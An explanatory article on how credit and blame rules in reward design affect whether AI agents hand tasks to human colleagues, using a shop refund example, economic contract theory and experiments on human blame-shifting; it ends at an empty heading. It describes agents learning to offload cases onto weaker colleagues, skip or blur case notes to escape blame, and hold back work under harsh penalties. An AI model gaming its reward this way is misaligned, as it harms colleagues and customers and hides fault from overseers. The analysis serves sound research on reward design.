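# How accountability rules for delegated work shape whether AI agents route tasks through humans

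## What it means for an AI agent to pass work to a person

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, carries out a task by taking actions such as looking things up, running software, and sending messages. Some of those actions pass work to another AI system or to a person. Developers often train agents by scoring their results, so they must decide how passed-on work affects the score. When an agent passes work to a person, the developer can raise the agent's score if the person does well, lower it if the person does badly, do both, or do neither. An agent trained under one of these rules may send people far more work than it would under another.

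For example, a customer might return an office chair to a shop that uses an AI agent for customer service and ask for a refund. The credit card used to buy the chair no longer exists, and the shop allows refunds only to the original card or to a gift card the customer already has. The agent can try to resolve the case itself, give it to a second AI agent that specialises in payments, or transfer the customer to a human colleague, who may have the power to make an exception. Any of these choices can lead to the right refund, a wrong one, or a customer who gives up. The agent learns how to handle such cases based on how the shop scores each outcome and whether the agent gets any reward for a transfer.

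The shop is the *principal*, the person or organisation that the agent works for and whose interests the score should serve. The agent is the *delegator* because it decides whether to do the task or pass it on. The *delegate* is the AI system or colleague that receives the task. If the agent splits the job into parts and starts other AI agents to do them, it is an *orchestrator* and they are its *subagents*. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory, permissions and subagents. It determines which choices the agent has, so an agent without a transfer tool can't learn to transfer anybody under any scoring rule. An *accountability rule* determines how much of the delegate's success, failure and cost counts in the delegator's score.

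The customer is none of these. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, keep affected people apart from the principal, because they can suffer from a bad decision without having delegated anything. (Zhu and Cai use "delegator" for the principal, which did after all hand its work to the agent. The word follows whoever is passing the work on.)

Real systems look much like the shop's. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes a support agent that T-Tech runs for customers of a referral programme. The agent can answer, ask a clarifying question, hand the conversation to a human operator, or send the customer back to general routing. It should hand over when the case needs authority it lacks, when the customer asks for an operator, or when a dispute stays unresolved, but not merely because a question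 is difficult. In an eight-day test on live customers, 80.8% of conversations closed without an operator, compared with 63.3% under the older scripted bot. The team points out that closing a conversation doesn't always mean solving the problem, but repeat contact within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. The two systems had different tools, documents and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the reward used in training.

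### How a reward shapes the choice

A *policy* is the learned rule by which an agent chooses its actions. For a language model it amounts to a set of probabilities: given this conversation, perhaps a 60% chance of trying to settle the refund and a 40% chance of transferring the customer. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts those probabilities by trial. The model makes many attempts, a program or another model gives each attempt a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts a little more probable and those in low-scoring attempts a little less. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, write the direction of the adjustment as

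∇J = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ) ]

where τ is one complete attempt, R(τ) its reward and p(τ) the probability that the model produces it. The term ∇ log p(τ) is the change in the model's internal numbers that would make the attempt more probable. The formula weights that change by the reward and averages over attempts (the E). Practical versions usually compare each reward with a typical one, so that only better-than-usual attempts gain.

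Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the chair refund. It settles the case itself six times, earning 1 for each of the three it gets right and 0 for the others. It transfers the customer four times, and the shop gives a flat 0.7 for each transfer. The overall average is 0.58. Transfers score 0.12 above that, while the model's own attempts, which average 0.5, score 0.08 below. The update therefore moves probability from settling to transferring, and further updates will do the same as long as the success rate and rewards stay the same. The update would be identical even if the human colleague got every transferred refund wrong.

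This calculation doesn't require the agent to fear blame or have any notion of it. A lookup table with two entries would drift toward transfers just as surely. A language model may also write out reasoning about who would be at fault, and that reasoning would be worth studying.

The formula assigns a single number to a whole attempt, which is too crude for delegation when a refund conversation may run to twenty steps. If the refund comes out right, a useless question at step three becomes more likely along with the decision that produced the right result. *Credit assignment* means working out which decisions, or which agents, were responsible for an outcome, so that learning strengthens the right ones. Zou and colleagues show how it can fail when an agent has to question somebody. In their medical task, the model interviews a simulated patient and then picks the best answer to a clinical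 question. A good question brings little reward if the model makes poor use of the reply, so training barely encourages good questions. Their trained model scored higher than the untrained one but depended less on the patient. Replacing every reply with "Unknown" cut the trained model's score from 61.0 to 55.5 and the untrained model's from 41.25 to 30.5.

Stoianov and colleagues had to account for transfers when they designed their reward. One version rewarded only precision, meaning how well the agent's evidence supported its factual claims. An agent can score well on precision by saying little, or by deferring to an operator, who then makes the claims instead. This version answered in text in 77.6% of test conversations, compared with 81.2% for a version that also rewarded covering the verifiable facts in a human operator's reply. The gap is small, and these figures don't separate transfers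 from clarifying questions and exits, so they are weak evidence about transfers alone. The team also limited transfers directly by giving a handoff no reward in training unless the customer's last message looked like a request for an operator, or the case seemed to need no lookup in the documents or customer records. The agent was neither rewarded nor penalized for what an operator would have done after the handoff.

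### Asking, handing over and hiring

An agent can route work through a person by asking a supervisor for help or approval, handing the case over, or hiring a worker. These arrangements differ in who holds authority, who pays, and who can take the blame.

When the shop's agent asks the refunds manager whether it may pay into a bank account, the manager has authority over the agent, but the agent keeps the task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes software in which an escalation sends the decision to a person, agent or process with more authority, and the agent stops until the answer arrives. Answering takes the manager's time. In the model of *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the human loses some labour if the agent asks and a larger amount if the agent acts and gets it wrong. Because the human bears both losses, the agent has no reason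 to weigh them unless its reward includes them. The human's attention can also be limited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who is available only now and then and answers at most one question per period, so one agent's question can keep another agent waiting.

Blame for an approved action falls partly on the agent that proposed it and partly on the manager who approved it. However, Zhu and Cai warn that people grow used to approval prompts and may approve whatever the agent presents confidently. A manager who does this has taken on responsibility without checking anything.

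When the agent hands over a case, the colleague receives the task along with the authority to finish it, and the agent's part ends. The shop pays for the colleague's time. Any later failure looks like the colleague's, even though the agent may have caused it by promising the customer something false, leaving half the facts out of the case notes, or transferring a customer it could have helped in a minute. Because the agent's part ends before the refund succeeds or fails, a developer who wants to include that result in the agent's score has to collect it separately.

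Now suppose the agent uses the shop's money to pay a courier to photograph the chair's damaged leg. The agent gives the courier instructions to follow, within whatever authority the shop has given it. If the agent can reject the photographs and withhold payment, the courier can easily get the blame, despite knowing least about the case. Websites such as RentAHuman already let agents post paid jobs for people, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists delegation from an AI agent to a human as a separate case. In a review that runs to August 2026, Zhu and Cai found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking such workers across institutions.

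### Training rewards, test scores and bills

An accountability rule may set the reward during training, the score in a test, or what somebody pays or owes once the agent is deployed. Only the training reward changes the agent's policy directly. A test score or a bill changes the agent only when a developer responds by choosing a different model, training the model to improve the score or reduce the bill, or rewriting the agent's instructions.

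*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The agent's instructions are to transfer a customer to a human if and only if the request lies outside its permitted actions. An attempt scores 1 if the final database matches the expected one and the agent gave the customer all the required information, and 0 otherwise. The test includes no human colleague, so what would happen after a transfer cannot affect the score.

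Scores like this one help determine which version of an agent gets deployed. Stoianov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of their agent with different rewards, and tested both on live customers. The first closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator. The second closed 84.4% with fewer critical errors, and the team deployed it. The policy customers encountered therefore depended on both the reward used to train it and the trial result used to select it.

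A developer can select only for what its evaluations measure. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that an agent can pass those evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the work. They asked 73 experienced users about such failures, and the kinds users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. This makes any accountability rule harder to apply, because people can't hold an agent accountable for a failure they haven't noticed.

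After deployment, the rule may be the vendor's price list. Since 12 March 2026, the software company Intercom has charged $0.99 when its customer-service agent, Fin, transfers a customer at a step where the buyer's written procedure calls for a transfer. The buyer pays nothing if Fin transfers the customer because it couldn't help or because the customer asked for a human, though the two kinds of transfer may look identical to the customer. According to *Fin pricing*, Intercom also bills a conversation as resolved when the customer gets an answer and then stays silent for 24 hours, but it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a similar arrangement at another vendor, with no charge in most cases that need escalation.

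Prices like these give the vendor a reason to want fewer unplanned transfers, which can affect the agent's behaviour in several ways. Sierra says its pricing is part of why it keeps tuning agents after launch. According to OpenAI, Intercom compares models by resolution rate and customer satisfaction in live tests. The news site VentureBeat reports that Intercom has also trained its own model by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, so the model is rewarded for something close to what Intercom charges for. The buyer has some influence too, because a shop that writes a transfer into its procedures pays for a transfer that would otherwise be free, and may decide to leave it out. Legal liability affects the agent just as indirectly. If the shop owes compensation for a botched refund, the model stays the same until somebody at the shop or its supplier changes something.

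### The missing experiment

Researchers know a fair amount about how rewards change policies, when agents ask for help, how tests score a transfer, and what vendors charge for, but little about how these steps together connect an accountability rule to the amount of work passed to people. No published experiment seems to vary how much blame an agent takes for a human delegate's failures and then measure how often the trained agent turns to humans.

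The closest study is by Zou and colleagues, who trained an agent on a telephone-company troubleshooting benchmark. Some repairs need the agent's own tools, and others need the customer, played by GPT-4o, to do something such as change a setting. When the agent was rewarded only for the final outcome, its early gains came largely from talking the customer through repairs, and it used its own tools less. After about 60 training steps, it succeeded mostly on cases the customer could fix and still did badly on those that needed its own tools. The researchers then changed how they assigned credit within each attempt, giving more to the agent's useful tool decisions. The agent kept using its tools and relied less on the customer, and after 70 steps its average reward was 0.50, compared with 0.20 without the change.

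This is decent evidence that where credit is placed affects how much work an agent shifts to someone else. But the customer was another language model, which couldn't get tired or hang up in annoyance, and the researchers never varied what the agent lost when the customer made a mistake. So far, we have mainly the arithmetic to show the effect of blame itself.

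## How credit and blame change the value of delegating

Suppose a correct refund for the office chair is worth 10 to the shop, in whatever unit the shop likes to count in. A botched refund costs it 20, since somebody then has to trace the money and calm the customer down. Passing the case to a human colleague costs 1 in the colleague's time. Write G for the gain from success, L for the loss from failure, k for the cost of delegating, and p for the probability that the delegate succeeds. On average, a delegated case is worth

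pG − (1 − p)L − k

to the shop. The agent's score for the same case depends on two more numbers. The *credit share*, c, is the fraction of the value of a delegate's success that the agent receives as reward. The *blame share*, b, is the fraction of the loss from a delegate's failure that the developer charges to the agent, and it can be larger than one. The agent's average score for delegating is

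V = pcG − (1 − p)bL − k

If c and b are both 1, the agent's score equals the value to the shop, so the choice that gives the agent the highest score is also the best one for the shop. Other values can make a different choice score highest.

Assume the agent gets all the credit and blame for work it does itself. It gets 80% of these refunds right, so handling a case itself is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, both to the shop and in the agent's score.

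### Too little blame, and too much

The colleague gets only 70% right. Over a hundred transferred cases, the shop gains 700 from good refunds, loses 600 on bad ones and spends 100 on the colleague's time, which leaves nothing. It would have made 400 if the agent had kept the cases. But suppose the developer gives the agent full credit for the colleague's successes and no blame for the failures, so that c = 1 and b = 0. A transfer now scores 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, compared with 4 for keeping the case. Training therefore makes transfers more probable, and the agent learns to hand work to somebody who does it worse. (This assumes that training finds the best-paid choice, which it doesn't always do.)

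Charging the agent enough of the blame reverses this. With a blame share of b, a transfer scores 7 − 6b − 1, which equals the score of 4 for keeping the case when b is 1/3. If b is higher, the agent keeps the case.

A third of the blame is enough to deter the agent from transferring cases to this colleague, but not to a colleague who gets 79% right. That colleague is still a worse choice than the agent, yet the agent will keep transferring cases to them until b reaches about 0.69. The shop should be indifferent about a transfer when the colleague succeeds 83% of the time. If the agent gets full credit, it has the same cut-off only when b = 1. If it gets no blame, it does better by transferring to anybody who gets more than half the refunds right.

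| Blame share (credit share 1) | Score for a human at 70% | Score for a human at 90% | Success rate above which the agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 83% |
| 2 | −6 | 4 | 90% |
| 3 | −12 | 2 | 93% |

The lower rows show the opposite error. A developer who has seen an agent offload its work onto colleagues might set a heavy penalty for every transfer that ends badly, say b = 3. Transferring to a colleague who gets 90% of cases right is worth 9 − 2 − 1 = 6 to the shop, so the agent should transfer the case. But the agent's score for the transfer is only 9 − 6 − 1 = 2, so it keeps work that the colleague would do better. It starts transferring to this colleague only when b drops below 2.

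The problem in both cases is that the developer penalizes failures unevenly. The agent offloads work when its own mistakes lower its score more than the same mistakes made by somebody else. If the developer ignored every failure, including the agent's own, that would be a terrible way to score refunds, but the agent wouldn't send work to the weaker colleague, because keeping the case would score 8 and transferring it would score 6.

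Making the credit and blame shares equal also isn't enough to get the agent to delegate. If both are 1/2, delegating to the colleague at 90% scores 0.5 × 7 − 1 = 2.5, and the agent keeps the case because it still gets full value for its own work. With this colleague, equal shares have to reach about 0.71 before the agent delegates.

### Risky cases and thin notes

The blame share also affects which cases the agent passes on. Suppose the agent and a colleague both succeed 80% of the time. A transfer then leaves the shop worse off by k = 1. But if the agent gets full credit and no blame for transferred cases, a transfer changes its score by (1 − p)L − k, the expected loss it avoids minus k. If a failure would lose 2, transferring lowers the agent's score by 0.6, so it keeps the case. If a failure would lose 20, transferring raises its score by 3, and at 40 the gain is 7. So when the colleague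 has time for only one case, the agent does best by sending the one that could do the most damage.

This is sometimes prudent. Developers often want an agent to send dangerous cases to people, who may be better at them or have authority the agent lacks. But a log of the agent transferring its riskiest cases doesn't show whether prudence was the reason. To find out, the shop would have to compare how often the agent and the colleague succeed on cases of the same kind.

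The colleague's success rate depends partly on the case notes the agent writes before the transfer. Suppose complete notes raise that rate by ten percentage points. To the shop this is worth 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3, because each extra success earns 10 and avoids a loss of 20. To an agent with full credit and no blame, it is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If writing the notes lowers the agent's payoff by 2, perhaps because the developer penalizes every extra step, the agent will skip them. With b = 1 the notes are worth 3 to the agent, so it writes them. With b = 3 they are worth 7, and the agent may write more than the colleague wants to read.

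Economists call this kind of problem multitasking. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, describes an employee who divides time between selling, which the firm measures exactly, and looking after the firm's reputation, which it measures badly through customer feedback. If time spent on one leaves less for the other, a strong reward for sales draws effort away from reputation. The firm can try to pay for reputation despite the poor measure, or it can pay less for sales. For the shop's agent, closing cases quickly is like selling, and writing good notes is like looking after reputation. A developer who can't trace failed refunds back to thin notes may still get better notes by rewarding speed less.

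Suppose the agent can also delegate to a subagent that gets 85% of refunds right, at a delegation cost of 1. The subagent is worth 8.5 − 3 − 1 = 4.5 to the shop, slightly more than the agent's own work. If the developer charges the agent for all of the subagent's failures but for no human failures, the subagent scores 4.5 and the colleague, who gets 70% right, scores 6, so the agent prefers the colleague. It would still do so if human time cost twice as much, because the transfer would score 5 even though the shop would lose 1 on it.

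A developer could create this imbalance without intending to. A subagent usually returns its result while the orchestrator is still running, so the result is easy to score. If nobody collects the results of tasks handed to humans, the agent isn't penalized when the human fails. Whether this pushes work toward humans depends on whether the agent still gets credit when the human succeeds.

### Counting neither credit nor blame

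Suppose the developer sets c and b both to 0. Every transfer then scores −1, the penalty for delegating, no matter who takes the case or how it turns out. The agent transfers a case only if it expects to score below −1 by handling the case itself. If q is the agent's own chance of success, this means 10q − 20(1 − q) < −1, or q below about 63%.

Under this rule, the developer doesn't need to follow a case after the transfer, and the agent can't gain by collecting credit for other people's work. But the cut-off stays at 63% however good the colleague is. If the colleague gets 90% right, the shop would like the agent to pass on every case where its own chance of success is below about 87%, so the agent keeps far too many. If the colleague gets 50% right, the shop would like transfers only below about 47%. An agent with a 60% chance would still pass that colleague the case, raising the shop's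 expected loss from 2 to 6. The agent also earns nothing for writing good notes, because it gets no credit when the colleague succeeds.

The developer can move the cut-off by adding a flat reward for each transfer, like the 0.7 in the earlier refund example. On the scale used here, a flat reward of 7 raises the score for a transfer to 6, which is what a transfer is worth to the shop when the colleague succeeds 90% of the time. The agent then makes the right choice as long as every colleague succeeds at that rate, but it keeps transferring as before when a weaker colleague comes on shift.

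Stoianov and colleagues trained T-Tech's support agent under roughly this kind of rule, but they also limited which handoffs could earn a reward, which partly makes up for the missing outcome. Such limits work best when the developer can say in advance which cases should go to a person. They help less when the right choice depends on who is available.

### Reasons not to charge everything

Setting c = b = 1 aligns the agent's score with the shop's interests, but research on human workers suggests why someone might choose other values. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the corresponding problem of *moral hazard*, in which one party takes an action that the other can't observe, and the other bears part of the result. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models a worker who chooses how much effort to make. Luck also affects the payoff, and the principal sees only the payoff.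 Tying pay closely to the payoff encourages effort but also exposes the worker to luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the principal has to compensate them for it. The best contract therefore ties pay less closely to the payoff, which weakens the incentive but gives the worker some insurance.

The conflict disappears if the worker is *risk-neutral*, which means they care only about average pay. The principal can then let the worker keep the whole result, good or bad, in return for a fixed rent. Harris and Raviv (1979) also found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent's actions. In the refund model, this arrangement sets c = b = 1 and subtracts a constant from every score, so the choice that scores best stays the same.

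Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it trains an agent to be risk-neutral about reward. Such an agent values a gamble between 10 and −20 at its average. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies economic contract theory to AI systems and includes risk aversion among the model's parameters, but a developer would have to train a real agent to be risk-averse. The usual economic reason for sheltering workers from bad outcomes, that they are risk-averse, therefore doesn't apply to most trained agents. Any case for charging these agents less than the full loss needs a different reason.

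#### Control and information

It can be reasonable to hold an agent accountable for a colleague's failure even when the agent doesn't control the colleague. The controllability principle in accounting says that a person's incentives should depend only on what that person can control. Holmström argues for a different reading, in which principals should use the most informative measure of performance they can get, even if it includes things outside the worker's control. The shop's agent controls whether to transfer the case, whom to send it to and what to put in the notes. The result carries some information about all of these choices, even though it also depends on how carefully the colleague reads the refund policy.

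Under Holmström's *informativeness principle*, an extra piece of information improves a contract if and only if it adds something about what the agent did that the existing measures don't show. He illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose locking the door makes a break-in less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence about whether the householder locked the door, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The insurer should therefore charge the householder a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest.

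When a refund fails, a missing receipt number in the agent's notes is useful evidence about what the agent did. A payment outage on the same day is also useful, because it suggests bad luck. So are the results of other agents who sent cases to the same colleague. Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found that comparing workers in this way is valuable only for the information it yields, and that competition for its own sake is worthless. The fixed deductible would suit the shop badly because the agent, unlike the householder, affects the size of the losses by choosing which cases to transfer. If the penalty were the same for every failed transfer, the agent would have no reason to care whether the colleague ruined a small refund or a huge one.

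The original proof relies on the first-order approach, a mathematical shortcut that checks only small changes in effort, but moving a case from the agent to a human is a larger change. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition for the value of information that accounts for larger changes, so the basic idea doesn't depend on the shortcut.

Information also has a use in training that the contract models leave out. Under full blame, a single refund scores either a large gain or a large loss, mostly because of luck. In the worked example, keeping a case is worth 4 more on average than giving it to the colleague at 70%, but individual scores swing by 30. Detecting a difference of 4 at the usual standard of two standard errors would take about 80 attempts at each choice. Better evidence about why a refund failed could reduce that number, so a developer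 has a reason to collect it even when training a risk-neutral agent. However, mistakes in assigning blame can make the reward worse.

#### Limited liability

Economists call a limit on how much a worker can lose *limited liability*. Holmstrom's 1979 model already includes one, a lower limit on pay set by the worker's wealth. Such a limit matters even for risk-neutral workers, because the principal can no longer make them bear the whole result. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, study a model in which the best contract under limited liability resembles a call option. It pays nothing when results are poor and pays more as they rise above a certain level. Like any option, it is worth more to its holder when results are more variable.

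An agent with full credit and no blame is in a similar position whenever it delegates. Suppose two kinds of case each have a 70% success rate and a delegation cost of 1. In the first, the shop gains 10 or loses 20. In the second, it gains 40 or loses 90. On average, delegating either kind is worth 0 to the shop, but the agent scores 6 for the first and 27 for the second.

An AI agent has no savings to protect, so any floor under its score comes from the scale the developer chooses. The floor causes trouble when some failures are far more serious than others and the score treats them alike. τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, gives 0 to every failed attempt, so an agent would score the same for a small mistaken refund as for a ruinous one. If all failures are equally serious, the floor does no harm. The developer can add 20 to every score, so that success scores 30 and failure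 scores 0, and subtract the same amount for delegating as before. The differences between choices stay the same. An employer who did this with wages would have to pay an extra 20 per case, but a developer can add reward points without spending money.

Limited liability can still constrain the company that supplies the agent. Under its pricing alone, a vendor that charges for each resolved conversation loses at most its fee when the agent mishandles one, even if the mistake costs the shop hundreds of dollars. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, show why such limits matter when several parties work on a project. Without them, the parties could bargain to an efficient arrangement no matter how the principal first divided the proceeds. Limited liability prevents this, so the principal has to consider how to divide the proceeds, which affects how it should delegate.

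#### When the delegate needs incentives too

The refund model treats the colleague's success rate as given, apart from the effect of the notes. In practice, it also depends on how careful the colleague is. Holmström showed in 1982 that dividing the credit and blame between the agent and the colleague, such as half each, can't produce the right amount of effort from both. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full version of the proof.

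Suppose a careful check raises the value of the team's work by 10 and takes the person who does it 8 worth of effort, so it is worth doing. If two people split the proceeds equally, whoever does the check gets only 5 of the extra 10 and won't do it. Each of them would need the full 10 to have the right incentive, but that would mean paying out 20 when the check adds only 10. The theorem covers every rule that pays out exactly what the team produces, including rules under which pay jumps suddenly.

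The solution is to stop requiring that the payments add up to the value of the team's output. In one of Border's examples, each member gets a bonus larger than the cost of the right effort if the team's output reaches its target. Otherwise, nobody gets anything and the money goes unspent. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that this works for risk-neutral members but not in general for risk-averse ones.

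Developers can mostly avoid the adding-up problem with AI agents. They can give both the orchestrator and the subagent the full value of a success and the full blame for a failure, because reward points don't run out. Making the agents' shares total 100% weakens both agents' incentives for no benefit, though it may look fair. When an agent works with a human colleague, the shop still faces the problem on the human's side, however it scores the agent, because the colleague's bonus is real money and the colleague probably dislikes risk.

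Holmström's solution also requires the principal to punish everybody when the team fails, including members who did their part. Many managers would balk at this. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models a principal who sees only the result and is unwilling to blame anyone who may be innocent. If the whole team is responsible, such a principal can't identify the culprit and blames nobody. The members foresee this, so none of them makes an effort. In the model, naming one person as responsible solves the problem, but only if the principal can't blame the others. If the principal still can, naming someone has no effect and the whole team is responsible again.

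A training program can penalise several agents for the same failure, but the developer who writes it may be reluctant to do so. Suppose the developer waives the penalty whenever it's unclear whether the agent or the colleague caused a failed refund. The agent's blame share is then effectively zero in those cases. Because the agent scores better when it's harder to tell who was at fault, training could favour vague notes even if nobody intended that. Giving the agent full blame for unclear failures would avoid this but make the reward noisier.

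Ray's model adds a supervisor to the team. The supervisor can observe the other agents' output more accurately by putting more effort into monitoring, but it needs its own incentives to do so. An orchestrator that could check a human's work before accepting it would be in much the same position. Checking takes effort, so if the orchestrator isn't penalized for failures, there is little reason to expect training to make checking more common.

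### People who delegate to avoid blame

There's good evidence that human delegators behave, to some extent, as this arithmetic predicts. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran an experiment with university students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each group had 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. One player, the delegator, could choose a fair division, with 5 points for everybody, or an unfair one, with 9 each for the delegator and a second player and 1 each for the other two. The delegator could also hand the choice to the second player, who couldn't refuse. Afterwards, one of the two remaining players could give up a point to take away a total of up to 7 points from the others, in any combination.

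These players mostly punished whoever had made the final choice. When the delegator chose the unfair division directly, the punishing players took an average of 4.27 points from the delegator. When the delegator handed over the choice and the second player chose the unfair division, they took only 1.31 points from the delegator and 3.96 from the second player. The delegator received 9 points before punishment in both cases, so delegating kept all of the gain and reduced the penalty to about 31% of its usual size. In the refund model, this roughly corresponds to a credit share of 1 and a blame share of 0.31.

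With punishment, 56% of delegators passed the choice on, compared with 17% in a version of the game without it. Passing it on also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Without punishment, delegators had no financial reason to pass the choice on, because they could take 9 points for certain and the second player might choose the fair division.

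This is strong evidence that the prospect of blame makes people delegate more. It's weaker evidence about the blame share, because the comparison was between games with and without punishment, so the penalty for the delegator's own unfair choices also changed. Another version, which comes closer to varying the share, let the delegator hand the choice to a computerised die but not to the second player. The die picked the unfair division 40% of the time. People can't easily blame a die, and they took 2.98 points from a delegator whose die came up unfair, compared with 4.64 for a direct unfair choice, which gives a blame share of about 0.64. Only 39% of delegators used the die. The fall from 56% is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but with 33 delegators in one group and 36 in the other, it could easily be chance.

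Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that fits the pattern of punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. A player's responsibility depends on how much their move raised the probability of the unfair result. Among the players who could delegate in the main experiment, 17% chose unfairly themselves and 56% delegated, and 40% of the players who received the choice chose unfairly. The chance of an unfair result was therefore about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it only to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raised it to 100%. By this measure, the delegator bears about 2% of the responsibility. The delegator's share of the punishment was larger, at about a quarter of the points that players took from the two.

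For the shop, a measure like this could greatly understate the delegator's blame, because it assigns almost none if most people in that position would have ended up with a similar risk. If an agent routinely transferred refunds to a weak colleague, the failures would come to look normal, and each further transfer would add little to the chance of failure that observers already expected. The blame share in the refund model avoids this problem because it depends on the loss itself, not on what observers have come to expect.

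People can shift blame onto someone who had no power to do better. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. The delegator still escaped some of the punishment and earned more than by choosing directly, while the intermediary was punished more than when the delegator had chosen. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. The appearance of a choice was therefore enough to attract blame, which is worrying for a human who approves an agent's proposals without any real alternative.

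Delegators can lose credit as well. *Receiving Credit* (Argenton, Potters and Yang, 2022) repeated the Zurich game online with American students, but let recipients give extra points instead of taking points away. A delegator who chose fairly received an average reward of 3.24 points, while one who delegated to a second player who chose fairly received 2.13. Recipients also gave some points to people who had done nothing, so 2.13 probably overstates the credit for delegating. If the baseline is 1.91, the researchers' estimate of what a bystander received, the delegator kept only about a sixth of the extra reward. Delegation was also uncommon, at 16% with rewards and 10% without, a difference that could be chance. People who expect to share the blame for a delegate's failures but not the credit for successes have little reason to delegate, as the refund model predicts when c is small.

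People delegate for reasons other than avoiding blame from others. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients got significantly less when a hired person decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Argenton and colleagues put the delegation rate in that research at 40%. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute the result to weaker responsibility on both sides: the person who hires feels less responsible for the outcome, and the person hired feels bound to follow orders. People who can hire again each round can also keep a decision-maker who shares very little, without ever asking for low sharing.

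The refund model doesn't include this kind of guilt, which also keeps people from taking everything they can. In the Zurich game with neither delegation nor punishment, 35% of the deciding players gave up 4 points to choose the fair division. An agent trained only on its own points would learn to take the 9 points available from the unfair one. Argenton and colleagues likewise found that most of their players passed up the option with the highest average earnings. So a trained agent might follow the incentives more closely than the students did, if training works well.

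The best parallel with training comes from another version of the Zurich experiment, in which 96 people played ten rounds in changing groups and saw the results after each round. The punishment pattern stayed about the same, but delegation rose from 53% of choices in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The players seem to have learned that delegating paid well. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's choices through the same kind of feedback. Still, people arrive at an experiment already knowing what blame is, and we can't tell from ten rounds whether they were learning about the payoffs or growing more comfortable acting on them.

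Language models complicate the comparison because they learn from human writing before this reward training begins. They may pick up people's habit of passing on unpleasant decisions, or their belief that doing so is wrong. None of these experiments tested whether this happens. Human judgement can also shape the reward. If people rate an agent's conversations and mostly blame the colleague who made the final mistake, the agent will have a low blame share even though no developer chose one.

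## Managers and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Researchers were training programs to delegate to other programs decades before anyone trained a language model to delegate a task such as issuing a refund. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, one policy, the manager, picks a *subgoal*, which is an intermediate result such as reaching a doorway. Another policy, the worker, then acts for several steps to try to reach it. The training algorithm updates the manager using the reward received while the worker was acting, and the manager picks another subgoal. The manager is the delegator and the worker is the delegate, although both usually belong to one program that controls one simulated robot.

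The split between manager and worker is meant to make long tasks easier to learn. Hardly anybody was concerned with accountability, but each design still has to specify how a worker's failure affects the manager's score.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the standard mathematical treatment of courses of action that may last many steps, which they call *options*. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it stops. For example, opening a door can start when there is a door, follows a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stops when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the same learner can choose between taking a single action itself and starting a longer option.

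When an option stops, the learner updates its estimate of what choosing that option is worth:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + η [ r + γᵐ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Q(s, o) is the current estimate of the total reward that follows from choosing option o in situation s. The option ran for m steps and ended in situation s′, and r is the total reward received during those steps. The *discount* γ, which is just below 1, makes later reward count for less, both within r and after s′. The max term is the estimated value of the best choice from s′. The step size η sets how far the estimate moves toward the new evidence.

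The formula has no term for who earned r. Suppose the shop's agent treats transferring a refund as an option that runs until the refund has succeeded or failed. Its current estimate for a transfer is 6, η is 0.1, and discounting is small enough to ignore. If the colleague botches the refund, r is −21 (the loss of 20 plus the cost of 1 for delegating), and the estimate drops to 6 + 0.1 × (−21 − 6) = 3.3. If the colleague gets it right, r is 9 and the estimate rises to 6.3. With a colleague who succeeds 70% of the time, the estimate will eventually hover around 0, the transfer's average value to the shop. So by default the manager gets full credit and full blame for whatever happens while the worker acts.

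This depends on when the option ends. If the software counts a transfer as finished once the customer leaves the agent's queue, the colleague's result never enters the update, so the credit and blame shares are both zero.

Sutton and colleagues also tested a learner that could only delegate. In a small grid of four rooms, they gave it options for walking to a doorway. With these options, it reached its goal much sooner than with single steps, even on the first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, it did worse in the long run than learners that could also take single steps, because none of its options ended at the goal.

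### Paying the worker to obey

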